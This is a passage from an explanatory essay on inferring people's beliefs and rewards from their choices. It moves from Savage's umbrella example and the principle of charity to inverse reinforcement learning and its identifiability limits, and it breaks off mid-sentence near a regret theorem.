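| 3 | 0.5 | 8/3, 0 | 6, 10 | 4.33, 5 |
| 27 | 0.9 | 8/27, 0 | 6, 10 | 0.87, 1 |

In the first row she hates getting wet but thinks it will probably stay dry, while in the last she is nearly sure it will rain and hardly minds. If the rain starts as she turns the corner, her neighbour should run after her with the umbrella if the first row describes her, but needn't bother if the last one does. He can't work out which row is right from anything she does, including any bet she might make on the weather.

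The neighbour might try telling her that the latest forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.5. If she is the woman in the first row and accepts this figure, taking the umbrella is now worth 7 and leaving it 5, so she will take it. The woman in the second row already thought the chance was 0.5, so it seems she should still leave hers. But she may take the news as a sign that the weather is getting worse and raise her estimate to 0.75. Taking the umbrella is then worth 3.5 to her and leaving it 2.5, so she takes it too. The neighbour can tell from her choice which woman she is only if he already knows how the news affects her beliefs.

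Savage's assumption would rule out this rescaling, which makes the same outcome worth less in one state than in another. We could try to satisfy the assumption by describing the outcomes more fully. Being sheltered from the rain and carrying an umbrella for nothing are different outcomes, so one can be worth 8 and the other 6. But the first can happen only when it rains and the second only when it doesn't, whereas Savage's method requires acts that could produce any outcome in any state.

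The economist Robert Aumann pressed a related objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man's wife is about to have an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet on her survival or on a fair coin toss, for the same prize. He will probably bet on her survival, because money will mean little to him if she dies. Suppose, for illustration, that any sum would then be worth a quarter as much to him. He will find a bet on her survival as good as a bet with an 80 per cent chance on a roulette wheel, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25). Savage's method therefore implies that he puts her chance of survival at 0.8, although he actually puts it at 0.5.

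The man's bets don't violate Savage's axioms. He prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies, and he would make the same bets whatever the prize. So the axioms can't guarantee that a prize is worth the same in every state. Savage replied that he could imagine the wife dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. That keeps the theory consistent, but nobody will ever observe a man choosing in that situation.

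### Charity

If choices can't separate beliefs from desires, the observer has to add assumptions. In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked which assumptions the observer would need in the hardest case, starting with no knowledge of a stranger's beliefs, desires or language. They called this problem radical interpretation.

Suppose someone says the same sentence whenever it rains. Davidson's interpreter will take it to mean that it is raining, but only because he assumes that the speaker notices the rain and says what she thinks. Davidson called this the principle of charity. We have to interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by our own standards, and attribute to them only mistakes we can explain. Davidson thought the same about preferences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, compared preference with length. If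 "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be unclear what a number for a length meant, so we should try to interpret "preferred to" as transitive too.

Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The beliefs and desires the interpreter assigns must make sense of what Karl does. Lewis later stressed that this is too weak a requirement, because for any sensible set of beliefs and desires there are perverse sets that fit the same behaviour, with odd beliefs and odd desires that cancel out. This is the general form of the umbrella problem. So Lewis also required charity. The interpreter should take Karl to believe roughly what he ought to believe given his evidence, and to want roughly what he ought to want given the life he has led. In practice this means what we would believe and want in his place,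 including the errors we would make.

If we applied a crude principle of charity and assumed that Romeo's beliefs are true, we would conclude that he knows Juliet is alive and wants to die anyway. Lewis's version starts from what Romeo has seen and heard, so we would conclude that he wants to be with her and falsely believes she is dead.

Economists have their own form of charity, called rational expectations, which assumes that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. If it rains on a quarter of mornings like this one, an economist who makes this assumption puts the woman's estimate of the chance of rain at 0.25, which leaves only the first row of the table.

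Daniel Dennett turned charity into a general method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. We work out what something ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act sensibly on both. In Dennett's example, a player who wants to beat a chess computer does better to assume that it is trying to win and can see the board than to study its circuits. In his view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be something whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Ross applies the idea to economics. For Ross, revealed preferences are real if they help to explain and predict patterns in behaviour that a purely physical description would miss.

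Davidson and Lewis would say that when we interpret someone charitably, we discover what she wants rather than partly decide it, because they thought that having beliefs and desires at all means fitting these principles reasonably well. This is persuasive as a general claim, since it would be hard to call someone's opinions beliefs if they had no connection with anything she had ever seen.

The principle of charity is less persuasive as a way to choose between the rows of the table. One neighbour thinks any sensible person hates getting soaked, so he concludes that the woman must have thought rain unlikely. Another thinks any sensible person would have noticed the black clouds, so he concludes that she doesn't much mind getting wet. The first assumes her desires are sensible and the second assumes her beliefs are, and the principle gives them no reason to prefer either assumption. Dennett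 allowed that two interpretations could predict behaviour equally well and that there might then be no further fact about which was right. That may satisfy someone who only wants to predict what she will do, but it doesn't help a neighbour decide whether to run after her.

So interpreting her charitably does mean partly assuming what she wants, though some assumptions are safer than others. If an observer saw her read a forecast of 25 per cent, he can fairly safely assume that she believed it, and then work out her utilities from her choices. Assuming that she wants what he would want is riskier. That is a normative assumption, meaning one about which preferences are reasonable or what counts as a mistake, and he can't get it from her behaviour. He also has to assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs and desires. If he doesn't know how rational she is, her choices have even more possible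 explanations.

### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

If we know what someone wants, we can also work out what they believe, and some software now looks for false beliefs in people's behaviour. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, inferred the beliefs of professional tennis players. A server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The researchers assumed that he wants to win the service game, so they gave him a reward of 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust think this assumption is reasonable and cite the study as a case where knowing the reward makes it possible to identify beliefs.

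The unknowns are then the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. If he thought that serving to the right at a certain score gave him an 80 per cent chance of winning the game, and serving to the left 75 per cent, he would nearly always serve to the right. But top players mix their serves, so if they are choosing well given their beliefs, they must think that the different directions give them about the same chance of winning the game.

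Anderson and colleagues looked for beliefs that would make each player's actual mixture of serves the best he could do. They allowed the chances to depend on the score and on "muscle memory", meaning the directions of the last two first serves. Estimating every situation separately would have required 1,788 probabilities, but they typically had only 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players, so they described each server's beliefs with 32 parameters. They fitted these to both where he served and what happened next. This is also a kind of charity, because it keeps his beliefs as close to the actual results as his choices allow.

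Researchers studied ten pairings of top players on hard courts, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. For most pairings, the different serve directions did not give equal chances of winning. By always choosing the best direction, Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 per cent, as long as Djokovic didn't notice and adapt. The researchers concluded that the players' main problem was mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. If the researchers are right, rational expectations can fail even among experts who have practised for years and have a lot of money at stake.

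In contrast, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to the theory. The disagreement seems to depend partly on whether the analysis includes muscle memory. When Anderson and colleagues tested whether each serve direction gave the same chance of winning the point, they rejected this for nine of the ten pairings, but for only two when they left muscle memory out.

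The players' goal is also less certain than it looks. The researchers tested whether the server tries to win the game, the current point or just the current serve. Winning the game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, winning the point for four and winning the serve for three. For the other two, a statistical model without any goal fitted better.

The beliefs that the method infers depend on the goal it assumes. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Federer. If he was trying to win the game, his serves imply beliefs that would give him only a 64 per cent chance of winning it. If he was trying to win each point, the implied chance of winning the game is 81 per cent. He therefore seems far too pessimistic under the first assumption and a good judge of his chances under the second. The researchers regard the shorter goals as a kind of short-sightedness, in which a player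 wants to win the game but thinks only about the current point. An observer who sees only his serves can't distinguish him from a player who just wants to win the point.

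## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward, and how much can it recover?

The tennis researchers assumed that they knew what a server wanted and inferred what he believed. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer usually assumes instead that he knows what a person believes about the effects of her actions, normally because he takes her beliefs to be correct, and infers which reward function she is maximising. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a problem of this kind for control systems in 1964, and economists had methods for it by the late 1980s. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 and soon found that any behaviour has far too many explanations.

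### Zero reward explains everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), started with an easy case, in which the observer knows a person's whole policy and she never makes a mistake. They asked which reward functions would make that policy optimal, meaning that in every state, the action she takes has an expected return at least as high as any other action's. A reward of zero for everything passes this test, because every action then has a return of zero and none is better than the one she took. The test therefore can't rule out that she is indifferent to everything, whatever she does.

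To choose among the many rewards that fit a person's behaviour, Ng and Russell looked for one that makes her policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, and it is reasonable to think that someone who does the same thing every day has a reason for it. But the wide margin is the observer's assumption, because a person who never makes mistakes will make the same choices whether she cares a little or a lot.

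According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well at a particular job. Understanding an animal requires finding the reward it actually has, but an engineer may be content with any reward that makes the machine do its job well.

### Matching an expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the engineer's side. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that somebody can list:

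R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

For a driver, one feature might be whether the car is in the middle lane, and another might be whether it has just hit something. The weights on these features are unknown. Abbeel and Ng remark that the "true" reward for driving may be personal happiness, but nobody knows how to write happiness as a function of where the cars are.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_kμ_k, where μᵢ is the discounted amount of feature i that the policy collects on average over a whole trip. A learner that collects the same average amounts as the expert therefore has the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

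Suppose an expert averages 6 units of middle-lane driving and 0.5 units of tailgating per trip. The learner has found one policy that averages 8 and 1, and another that averages 4 and 0. If it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them, it averages 6 and 0.5. Its average reward then equals the expert's, even if nobody knows whether the expert hates tailgating or enjoys it.

The algorithm finds suitable policies as follows:

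1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights that give the expert the biggest advantage over every policy found so far.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Some mixture of the policies then matches the expert.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the process ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They also note that it may never find the expert's own reward. An engineer can reasonably accept this, but the coin-tossing driver may not drive like the expert. It tailgates on half its trips and never on the others, while the expert may do a little on every trip. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the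 expert cares about something missing from the list, such as not waking a baby in the back seat, the learner can do worse by an amount that grows with how much that feature matters.

### Noisy choices

Brian Ziebart and colleagues later objected that these methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart's group pointed out that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always leave out something the expert cared about.

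Most later methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The probability of choosing a is then

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. Computer scientists call this the softmax formula, and they call a person who follows it Boltzmann rational. The rationality parameter β says how sensitive she is to differences in value. If β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she takes the best option more and more reliably.

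With two options, the formula is easy to run backwards. If she chooses a over b with probability p, then

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose she takes the café route to work on 73 per cent of mornings and the direct route on the rest. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So if β = 1, the café route is worth about 1 unit more to her than the direct route. If β = 2, it is worth about 0.5 more, because a more careful chooser needs a smaller difference to reach the same 73 per cent. Suppose for now that β = 1, since inferring rewards without knowing β is a separate problem.

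Her inconsistency helps the observer. When she always took the café route, he couldn't tell a mild preference from a strong one, and zero reward fitted her behaviour as well as any other reward. Now zero reward predicts a 50–50 split, which he can see is wrong, and he can use how often she takes the other route to estimate how close the two are in reward.

In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the formula in a method called Bayesian IRL. The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it as he watches. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that the café route is worth 1 more to her or that she is indifferent, and then sees her take it on eight mornings out of ten. The exact sequence of choices he saw has a probability of 0.73⁸ × 0.27² ≈ 0.0059 if she prefers the café route and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0010 if she is indifferent. The first is about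 six times the second, so he should now be about 86 per cent confident that she prefers it. The method can leave several rewards plausible, and an observer who has seen little will stay unsure. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's wide-margin rule amounts to picking the most probable reward when the observer starts out believing that most rewards are close to zero.

### Maximum entropy and the fitting loop

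Ziebart and colleagues reached the softmax formula differently. They chose the most random of the many policies whose feature totals match the expert's, on the principle that a model shouldn't include any pattern that the data don't require. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), so the method is called maximum entropy IRL. When they solved for this policy, they got the softmax formula, with a weight for each feature.

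The two methods calculate Q slightly differently. In Bayesian IRL, the person plans as though she will choose perfectly from the next step on, so any randomness in her behaviour is an error. In maximum entropy IRL, the value of reaching a state depends on everything she might do there:

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)), and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

Under this definition, having more options increases a junction's value. If β = 1, a junction with one road worth 2 has a value of 2, but a junction with two such roads has a value of 2 + ln 2, or about 2.7.

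To fit the weights, a computer repeats three steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Using the current weights, work back from the destination to find V and Q for every state, and from them the policy.
2. **Forward pass.** Follow that policy from the start and work out how much of each feature it collects on average.
3. **Update.** Compare these totals with the person's. Raise the weight of any feature that she collects more of than the model does, and lower the weight of any that she collects less of.

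In the simplest case, a cyclist chooses between two routes that differ only in that one goes over a hill, and she takes the hill on 27 per cent of trips. The computer starts with a weight of 0 for hills, which predicts 50 per cent. That is 0.23 too high, so it lowers the weight to −0.23. The prediction falls to 44 per cent, which is still 0.17 too high, so it lowers the weight to −0.40, and the prediction falls to 40 per cent. The changes get smaller each time, and the weight settles near −1, as the formula for two options predicts. This procedure finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

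Ziebart's team tried this on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in a set of trips held back for testing.

### The same formula in economics

Economists had been using the formula for decades. Daniel McFadden derived it in 1973 for single choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to choices over time, in a study of when to replace bus engines. Economists call models like Rust's dynamic discrete choice models.

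They explain the noise differently. In Rust's model, the person always takes the best option, but part of her reward is hidden from the observer. Each action a is worth Q(s, a) + ε(a), where only she knows ε(a). On a morning when she goes straight to work, for example, she may be late or may already have had coffee. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the probability that a particular action is best is given exactly by the softmax formula. The model also explains why having more options is valuable, because with more roads there is a better chance that one of them suits her that day.

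Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and maximum entropy IRL are the same model. To see why for a single choice, suppose that a person has no hidden rewards but likes to vary what she does, so she picks the probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ q(a) ln q(a).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another doesn't change the quantity being maximised, so ln q(a) = βQ(a) + constant, which is the softmax formula again. Kang shows that the equations for V and Q also agree over time, so nobody could tell which explanation is right from a record of what people did, however long.

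Which explanation is right still matters to anyone who wants to help the woman. If she walks directly 27 per cent of the time by mistake, a friend who steers her to the café every morning is helping, but if she has a reason each time, he is getting in her way. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account and say it isn't clear why anyone would care about randomness for its own sake. They also mention a third account, by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which people choose imperfectly because finding out about their options takes effort. In that case, a friend would help her more by giving her better information than by deciding for her.

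### Google Maps

The Google Maps study mentioned earlier, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), is the largest published application of IRL. The researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to the 110 million trips, on a road network with about 200 million states. They split the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.

The improvements in route quality, 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for mopeds and scooters, are relative increases in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The researchers compared these matches with those of an older system, which looked for the fastest route and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 per cent. This is a large gain in predicting what people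 do, but it doesn't measure whether they liked the routes better. Since the trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, many of them were presumably following its existing suggestions.

In nine test cities, the older system matched 42.7 per cent of car trips. A reward based only on general features of roads, such as travel time, distance and surface, matched 45.5 per cent. Giving each stretch of road its own parameter, without a neural network, raised this to 49.3 per cent, and the full model reached 50.3 per cent. These results suggest that most of the improvement came from facts about individual roads rather than general tastes.

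In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road, which cancelled the penalty for private property. The reward is very useful for giving directions because it corrects the map's mistake, but it is misleading as an account of what drivers want, because they don't especially like that road. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's real preferences.

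They also found a better way of calculating Q than either of the standard ones. It assumes that drivers consider every possible way through the next ten steps and then take the best route from there. The researchers suggest that people may really plan like this.

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review transport research of this kind and warn that a model can match people's routes without recovering their preferences. A reward that reproduces today's traffic may still give bad predictions of how people will respond to a new toll or a closed road. They find good evidence that the methods work on large networks, but little from studies that checked predictions against real changes to the roads.

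### What stays open if the person is rational?

Map errors and missing features are practical problems that better data might solve. But the observer can't work out a person's reward function even if all the method's assumptions are true and he has watched her for long enough to know her policy exactly. The assumptions are that she chooses by the softmax formula with β = 1, that her beliefs are correct, and that the observer knows her beliefs and her discount factor.

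If there are 10 states with 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy has 4 probabilities in each state, but they have to add up to 1, so only 3 are free, which makes 30 in all. The observer is therefore 10 numbers short of determining the reward function, one for each state. If he also didn't know her beliefs about where each action leads, he would need another 400 numbers for the probability of reaching each of the 10 states from each state after each action.

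The missing numbers have a simple form. Pick any number h(s) for each state and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

This works like a deposit. The person receives h when she enters a state and pays it back when she leaves. Over a whole course of events, the extra payments are

(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + γ²(γh(s₃) − h(s₂)) + …

and everything cancels except −h(s₀). (If the trip ends, we set h to 0 at the end.) Where she started doesn't depend on what she does next, so the value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, h(s). In the softmax formula, the top and bottom are both multiplied by exp(−βh(s)), and the probabilities stay the same. Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 and called it potential-based reward shaping. It is a relative of the rescaling in the umbrella example, which exchanged beliefs for desires. Here the beliefs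 stay fixed, and the exchange is between rewards now and rewards later.

Nothing else stays open. According to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for the economists' model in 2002. If β = 1, the softmax formula gives ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and putting in the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term because he has seen how often she takes each action. V can be any function, and each choice of V gives a different reward that fits her behaviour perfectly. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour can therefore differ only through V, which is the kind of difference h describes.

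If we set V to 0 everywhere, we get one of these rewards, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), which is the logarithm of how often she takes action a in state s. This reward fits any policy in which every action has some chance, but it does little more than restate her behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses it as a starting point for better estimates.

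### The walk to the café

A small example shows when the missing numbers matter. Each morning, a woman reaches a corner where she can go straight on to work or go by way of a café. Her reward is −1 for walking to the café, 3 for being there, and 1 for going straight on, without discounting (γ = 1). An observer who doesn't know her rewards sets h(café) = 5 and h = 0 everywhere else.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
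|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Being in the café | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Café route, total | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, the café route is worth 1 more than going straight on, so she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. But in the first column she puts up with the walk because she likes the café, while in the second she loves the walk and puts up with the café. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

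Now the café closes, and the street it was on leads straight to her office. Both rewards fitted everything she had done before, but they lead to different predictions here. With the true reward, the old café route is worth −1 and going straight on is still worth 1, so she should go straight on, and the formula predicts that she will take the café route on only 12 per cent of mornings. With the shaped reward, the café route is worth 4, and the formula predicts that she will take it on 95 per cent of mornings.

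The same problem arises if someone tries to help her. Suppose the café is still open and a friend at the corner offers to drive her there, with no penalty for the ride itself. She should accept if the first column is right, because being in the café is worth 3, but refuse if the second is right, because the café is the part she dislikes. Helpers often let people get things without the usual effort, so they are especially likely to run into this problem.

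### When the missing numbers don't matter

Other changes are harmless. If the friend only wants to know whether the café route is better for her than going straight on, both columns give the same answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that every reward that fits a person's behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Even the logarithm of how often she takes each action is a good enough reward for comparing policies under those conditions.

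Every fitting reward also gives the same prediction when an option is removed. If the council closes a bridge, the remaining roads still lead where they did before, so the deposits still cancel, and the prediction about which way a commuter will go instead is the same for every fitting reward. The same is true if an option becomes better or worse by an amount that the observer knows. If going straight on became worth 2 more to the woman at the corner, she would now prefer it by 3 to 2 under both columns. But when an action leads somewhere new, fitting rewards can give different predictions. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who studied which predictions of this kind hold for every fitting reward and found that some important ones do.

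This helps explain why Google can give good directions without knowing what drivers want. If all drivers enjoyed gaining height and disliked losing it equally, this taste would never affect their choice of route, because every route between the same two places has the same net change in height. No number of trips could reveal it. Google doesn't need to know about this taste to recommend a route, but a planner deciding whether to build houses on a hill might need to know about it.

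In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to classify changes to a reward function. They worked out which changes leave each kind of data the same, and which make no difference to each use of the reward. Data are good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to that use. The paper also partly ranks kinds of data by how much each leaves undetermined about the reward. The table applies the idea to the cases above.

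| What the observer knows | What stays open | Good enough for |
|---|---|---|
| The best action in each state | Any reward that keeps that action best, including zero | Copying the person |
| How often she takes each action | h(s) for every state | Comparing her plans while the world stays the same |
| How often she takes each action in two sufficiently different worlds | One constant, added to everything | Predicting what she will do in other worlds |

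### Assuming one reward in each state

The observer lacks one number in each state but can assume a value for it. Economists do this by choosing an "anchor action" in each state and treating its reward as known. In Rust's bus study, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a price. In other studies, it is doing nothing or leaving the market.

Suppose the observer knows that going straight on at the corner is worth 1 and being in the café is worth 3. From the 73 per cent, he works out that the café route is worth 1 more than going straight on, so 2 in total. He subtracts the 3 for the café and gets −1 for the walk, which is correct. In larger problems he has to find V for all the states together, but Kang shows that there is always exactly one solution.

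If the anchor is wrong, though, everything that depends on it is wrong too. The woman has no decision to make inside the café, so an observer might set its reward to 0 for convenience. He would then conclude that the walk is worth 2, and when the café closed he would expect her to keep going that way on 73 per cent of mornings, when the correct figure is 12 per cent. He could not have detected the error from her earlier behaviour.

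Kang says that an anchor is only a normalisation, like choosing where to put zero on a scale, because it doesn't restrict what behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right about fitting past behaviour, but the café example supports Rawat and Rust on predicting what happens after a change. An anchor is harmless there only if the missing numbers don't affect the prediction.

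Sometimes a good anchor is available. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read online fiction in instalments. A reader may pay for a dull chapter because she wants to find out what happens in the next one, so her purchases alone don't show how much she enjoys each chapter. As their anchor, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets a reward of 0 from then on, which let them separate enjoyment of a chapter from the desire to find out what happens next. They concluded that publishers would earn more by giving away the weaker chapters and charging for the gripping ones.

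*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the requirement more flexible by letting the observer use the average reward in each state instead of the reward of one action. He still needs information that isn't in the choices. In medicine, for example, he could set the average using separate records of how patients in each condition fared.

### Assuming a simpler reward

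Another approach is to assume that the reward has a simple form. Abbeel and Ng's list of features does this if it is short enough to leave the observer with fewer unknowns. A popular alternative is to assume that the reward depends only on where a person is, not on what she does there.

Justin Fu and colleagues used this assumption in a 2018 method called adversarial IRL. One neural network learns to tell the expert's steps from a learner's, while the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable. The network's score has one part for the reward and another for h, which is meant to capture whatever is specific to the current environment. In one test, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an older method, which doesn't separate the two parts, couldn't move, but the one with the separated reward learned to crawl.

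But the method separates the parts correctly only under certain conditions. Kang lists four: the reward must depend only on the state, an action taken in a given state must always have the same result, the states must be connected in the right way, and training must reach an exact balance between the two networks. If any of these fails, the deposits can get back into the reward. The walk to the café already fails the first condition, because its reward depends partly on the act of walking.

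If tastes change over time, behaviour leaves even more of the reward undetermined, because there is now an unknown number for each state at each moment. Shehab and colleagues therefore assume that tastes change as seldom as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest changes consistent with the behaviour, though the person's tastes may have changed more often.

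### Watching in more than one environment

The observer can avoid guessing if he sees the same person choose in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that her choices in two sufficiently different environments determine her reward function up to an added constant. Choices made with two different discount factors can do the same.

The closed café shows how this works. Write w for the reward of the walk, c for the café and d for going straight on. While the café is open, she takes the café route on 73 per cent of mornings, so

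w + c − d = 1.

After it closes, she takes that route on 12 per cent of mornings. The logarithm of 0.12/0.88 is about −2, so

w − d = −2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = 3. The observer has found out that she likes the café, without assuming anything about how much. He still doesn't know w and d separately, only that the walk is worth 2 less than going straight on. But she has to do one or the other, so adding the same amount to both never affects her choice at the corner.

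The two environments have to differ in a way that helps distinguish between possible explanations of her behaviour. If the council had changed a street on the other side of town, the observer would have learned nothing about the café. Her reward also has to stay the same, and she has to know what has changed. If she takes the old route for a week because she hasn't heard that the café has closed, an observer who assumes she has heard will conclude that she loves the walk. Somebody also has to make the change or wait for one. This is easy with a simulated ant but harder with people, and nobody would cause some of the changes that matter most, such as a serious illness, just to see what a person does.

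A second environment can also show the observer that his assumptions are wrong. In a single environment he couldn't tell, because the logarithm of how often she takes each action in each state is a reward function that always fits her behaviour. It fits even if she chooses badly or on some quite different principle, so it needn't be her reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions, two environments give him 60 numbers to fit with 40 unknowns. If she doesn't choose by the softmax formula, usually no reward function will fit both environments.

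## What can be inferred if nobody knows how rational the person is?

Watching someone in two environments can show that she doesn't choose by the softmax formula, but not how she does choose. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that unlimited data would not remove this difficulty. He imagines a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because the computer has nothing left to observe or predict, and he thinks even this version remains wide open.

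Suppose the table describes the head of a city's planning office. A perfectly accurate model of her would plan the city exactly as she does, including the roads she later regrets. That is enough if the aim is to replace her for a week. Planning better than she does, by her own standards, requires knowing which of her decisions were mistakes, and more accurate predictions won't show that. "The error model isn't an afterthought", Christiano writes, because it determines which parts of her behaviour a machine should keep and which it should improve on.

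The error models in use when Christiano wrote were simple, and most assumed that people choose randomly but are more likely to choose better actions, as in the softmax formula. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with random errors added. He expects that describing all the ways they fall short of rationality would be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. If we asked what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want a machine to help them with. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a crude model of their errors is roughly right.

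### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table alone can't settle the question. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore covers everything between what a person wants and what she does, including her skill, biases and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For simplicity, they assume that the person always does the same thing in the same state, and that the observer knows her whole policy and how the world works.

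Consider a man who eats cake whenever someone offers it to him. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for eating cake | Reward for refusing | What he is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | He likes cake and gets what he likes. |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | He hates cake and always does what he likes least. |
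| Eats cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | He doesn't care about cake and eats it out of habit. |

All three predict that he will eat the next slice. But someone who wants to help him should offer him cake in the first case and hide it in the second, and in the third it makes no difference.

The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about her planner. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

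They also show that any planner that can produce the policy will produce it for at least one reward function. An observer who assumes the wrong degree of rationality may therefore still find a reward function that fits the behaviour. For example, if he assumes that the cake eater always does what best satisfies his own preferences, he can find a reward function under which the man also dropped his plate because he wanted to.

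This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the person is known to be rational. A second environment helped in that case because the observer knew how she would respond to it if she had a given reward. When nobody knows how rational the person is, a second environment only makes the policy longer. If the man also eats cake at weddings and in hospital, the observer can add both to the list of his habits.

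Even an observer who is sure of the softmax formula needs to know whether β is positive to tell which option a person prefers. The woman who takes the café route to work on 73 per cent of mornings may have β = 1 and find that route better by 1, or β = −1 and find it worse by 1. An observer who assumes that β is positive can conclude that she prefers the café route, though not how strongly. But that assumption already implies that she is better than chance at getting what she wants.

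### How badly can a helper do?

Suppose a helper can bring someone up to ten slices of cake and doesn't know whether each slice is worth 1 or −1 to her. If she loves cake, she is 10 − k worse off with k slices than with ten. If she hates it, she is k worse off with k slices than with none. These two losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, however many slices the helper brings.

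The loss from following a policy instead of the best one is called regret. In symbols, Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and V*(R) is the highest return that any policy could get. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy π,

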